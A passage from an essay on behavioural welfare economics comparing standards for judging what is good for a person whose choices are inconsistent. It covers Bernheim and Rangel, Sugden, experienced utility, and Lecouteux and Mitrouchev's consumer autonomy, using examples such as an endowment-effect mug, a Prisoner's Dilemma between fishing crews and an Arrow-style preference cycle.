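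Bernheim concludes that choices are a better guide, because when Norma chooses, she weighs everything she cares about to select an option, and a policymaker has to do the same for her. But Grace has weighed the mug against $5 twice, for the same purpose, and reached different conclusions. Bernheim would point out that people's reports of their feelings can also conflict. This is a good reason not to expect such reports to remove inconsistency, but they can still be useful evidence when people's choices leave a question open.

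### Seeing the mug from both sides

In *The view from manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose that Grace settle the matter by comparing her own different perspectives. They contrast this with the approach of Sugden, who accepts whatever she judges best in her present situation, and that of economists who look for true preferences by trying to judge from no particular situation.

Their example is a diner deciding whether to order a large dessert that will make him sleepy in the afternoon. At lunch he can fairly object to spoiling the end of his meal by skipping it, and in the afternoon he can fairly object to having ruined his work by eating it. Neither objection automatically takes priority. But if he considers both before he orders, he can take responsibility for the decision and has no legitimate complaint later.

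They define the context of a choice as whatever influences it without being relevant to how good the options are. A cake's position on the buffet might be an example. Under their criterion, self-determination, one situation is better than another if the influences a person doesn't know about in the first are only some of those she doesn't know about in the second. Economists don't have to decide which influences are relevant, because the person can do that once she knows about them.

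Grace may not realise that owning the mug has more than doubled the price she puts on it. On this view, someone should tell her, and she should imagine having to choose between a mug and $5. She may then sell the mug, or keep it because it is hers. Either decision is acceptable, and she may decide differently on another day. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev even allow a diner to use a dessert's position as a convenient way to choose.

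This is sensible advice, but as a standard of welfare it has odd results. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev say it is better for a man to overeat while knowing why and being content with his reasons than to eat healthily without realising that he does so out of shame about his weight. The first man may understand himself better, but his life isn't obviously going better, especially if he becomes seriously ill. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev openly want to shift attention from how well people satisfy their preferences to how people form those preferences.

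The criterion also can't rank two situations in which people are unaware of different things. For example, it gives a health ministry no basis for choosing between a campaign about the addictive power of sugar and one about the tricks of food marketing. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest giving priority to whichever influence affects behaviour more, which seems a reasonable fix.

Bernheim points out that choosing how to face a decision is just one more choice, and the same could be true of Grace's reflections. She may reach a different conclusion if she imagines being a chooser while holding the mug than if she does so the day before she gets it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev can answer that they care whether she compared the perspectives, not what she concluded. But that doesn't tell us whether the mug or the $5 is better for her.

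### Commitments that clash

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev have also explained why these standards disagree. They identify three commitments about how a person's welfare relates to her choices:

- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for her is the same in every context.
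- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her in that context.

Economists could hold all three commitments if Grace made the same choice in every context. Suppose she always took the mug over $5. The mug would then be better for her, as the first commitment requires, and better in every context, as the second requires. She would also always choose the better option, as the third requires. Traditional welfare economists assumed that people choose consistently, so they never had to decide which commitment mattered most.

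Grace takes the mug in one context and the $5 in the other. Normative individualism now permits either verdict. Consumer sovereignty implies that the mug is better for her as an owner and the $5 better for her as a chooser, and normative context-independence forbids exactly that. Economists have to give up one of the last two, or say nothing about her case. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev classify the main approaches roughly as follows:

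| Standard | Normative individualism | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | Intended, but doubtful | Yes | No |
| Unambiguous choice | Yes | Where choices agree | Where choices agree |
| Opportunity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experienced utility | Doubtful | No | No |

It is doubtful whether true preferences satisfy individualism, because economists may impose a consistency that the person never asked for. The problem with experienced utility is that someone else decides that her experiences from moment to moment should be added up.

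If we keep all of Grace's choices and combine them into one ranking by majority vote, the result can be a cycle. Suppose she can have the mug, $5 or a pen, and her ranking depends on the time of day. In the morning it is mug, $5, pen. At lunch it is $5, pen, mug. In the evening it is pen, mug, $5. The mug beats $5 at two of the three times, $5 beats the pen at two, and the pen beats the mug at two.

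Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that combining a person's rankings from different contexts raises the same problem Arrow found in combining different people's rankings. With three or more options, no method can always produce a complete and consistent ranking if it must also follow any ranking she holds in every context, compare two options only by how she ranks those two, and not always adopt the ranking from one particular context. Economists who use true preferences give up the last condition by adopting her ranking from an imaginary context in which she makes no errors. Bernheim and Rangel instead accept an incomplete ranking.

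Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that economists should spend less time defining welfare and more time working out when people make errors. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy. Under this standard, we may take Grace's choice as showing what is better for her only if she knows about every feature of the context that influences her. If she doesn't realise that owning the mug affects the price she asks for it, we shouldn't assume that she is right to refuse $5.

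Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that the person must accept the influence as well as know about it, since a heroin user may know exactly what is influencing him and wish that it weren't. If Grace knows that she values the mug more because it is hers, and is happy with that, we can take her refusal at face value.

This is an attractive compromise between trusting all choices and correcting them from outside, and it explains why we worry about hidden manipulation. But it is only part of a standard. If Grace fails the test, we still don't know whether she should have sold. She may also accept the influence while holding the mug and reject it a week later. And a person can know about every irrelevant influence and still lack an important fact. A customer may know that he chose an energy supplier for its cheerful logo, and not mind, but not know that its rival charges £150 less. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev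 would need a further condition about information, such as Bernheim's, to count his choice as a mistake.

### Do the three objections return?

None of these standards requires people to have consistent preferences, so none treats a departure from rational choice theory as a mistake in itself. Sarah could accept a £5 offer described as insurance and refuse it when her friend calls it a bet, and neither answer would have to be wrong. But a standard of experienced utility can similarly treat choosing less pleasure as a mistake. The woman who gave up her career for her brother may have knowingly chosen a less pleasant life, which would be a mistake only if she was aiming at pleasure.

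Sugden avoids the objection most completely, because he doesn't classify choices as mistakes. But he therefore has little to say when someone exploits choices that others would call mistakes. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev contrast a baker who puts her best cakes in the window with a supermarket that pumps out scents to change its customers' moods. Many people would object only to the supermarket, but Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't clearly distinguish the two, since customers can buy the same things either way.

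Bernheim and Rangel's method is harder to apply when results depend on what other people do. Both fishing crews would rather hold back together than fish hard together, but an economist using the method could learn this only by seeing a crew choose between those two joint results, and no crew ever makes that choice. Bernheim suggests filling such gaps with experiments, or by using people's reports of how they feel to predict what they would choose.

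By the opportunity criterion, giving each crew the option to fish hard looks like an improvement, even though both crews end up worse off. Fumagalli raises this objection about Prisoner's Dilemmas in general. Sugden could reply that the crews should also be free to make a binding agreement to limit their fishing. This would fit his view that people can supply public goods through something like voluntary exchange. The reply is a good one for two crews, but a binding agreement is much less practical for millions of households whose saving affects one another's incomes.

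Experienced utility does better here because we can compare how people feel under two arrangements without anyone having to choose between them, though we need people who have lived under both, or under something similar. The self-determination criterion does worse. The email about health insurance passes it because the email made employees more aware of their inertia, even though most of them ended up worse off. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev explicitly leave aside the effects of one person's behaviour on others.

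In the original case, if it hurts Grace to sell her mug, then getting $5 with the hurt is a different result from getting $5 without it, and her two choices may not conflict. An economist using Bernheim and Rangel's method could then say that Grace is better off keeping a mug she owns, and better off taking $5 than a mug she doesn't own. But the economist first has to decide whether the hurt is part of the result or an irrelevant feature of the situation. Reck and Seibold faced the same decision about German pensions.

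Sugden's criterion leaves feelings out. A woman who gives £5 to a charity collector because she would feel guilty about refusing has one more option than if he had not come, but she wishes he had stayed at home. Experienced utility counts her guilt, but it also counts every other feeling, including those people don't want to be rid of. By this standard, a widow's grief is simply a loss, and a fake machine for purifying Happyville's water would be as good as a real one if nobody found out.

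Consumer autonomy requires people to accept the influence of their feelings on their choices, but it doesn't require those feelings to be reasonable. Tom drives because he is afraid of flying. He knows this, knows that flying is safer, and wishes he weren't afraid. His choice isn't autonomous, so we can't conclude from it that driving is better for him. But he will still be frightened if he flies, and making him more aware of his fear won't help.
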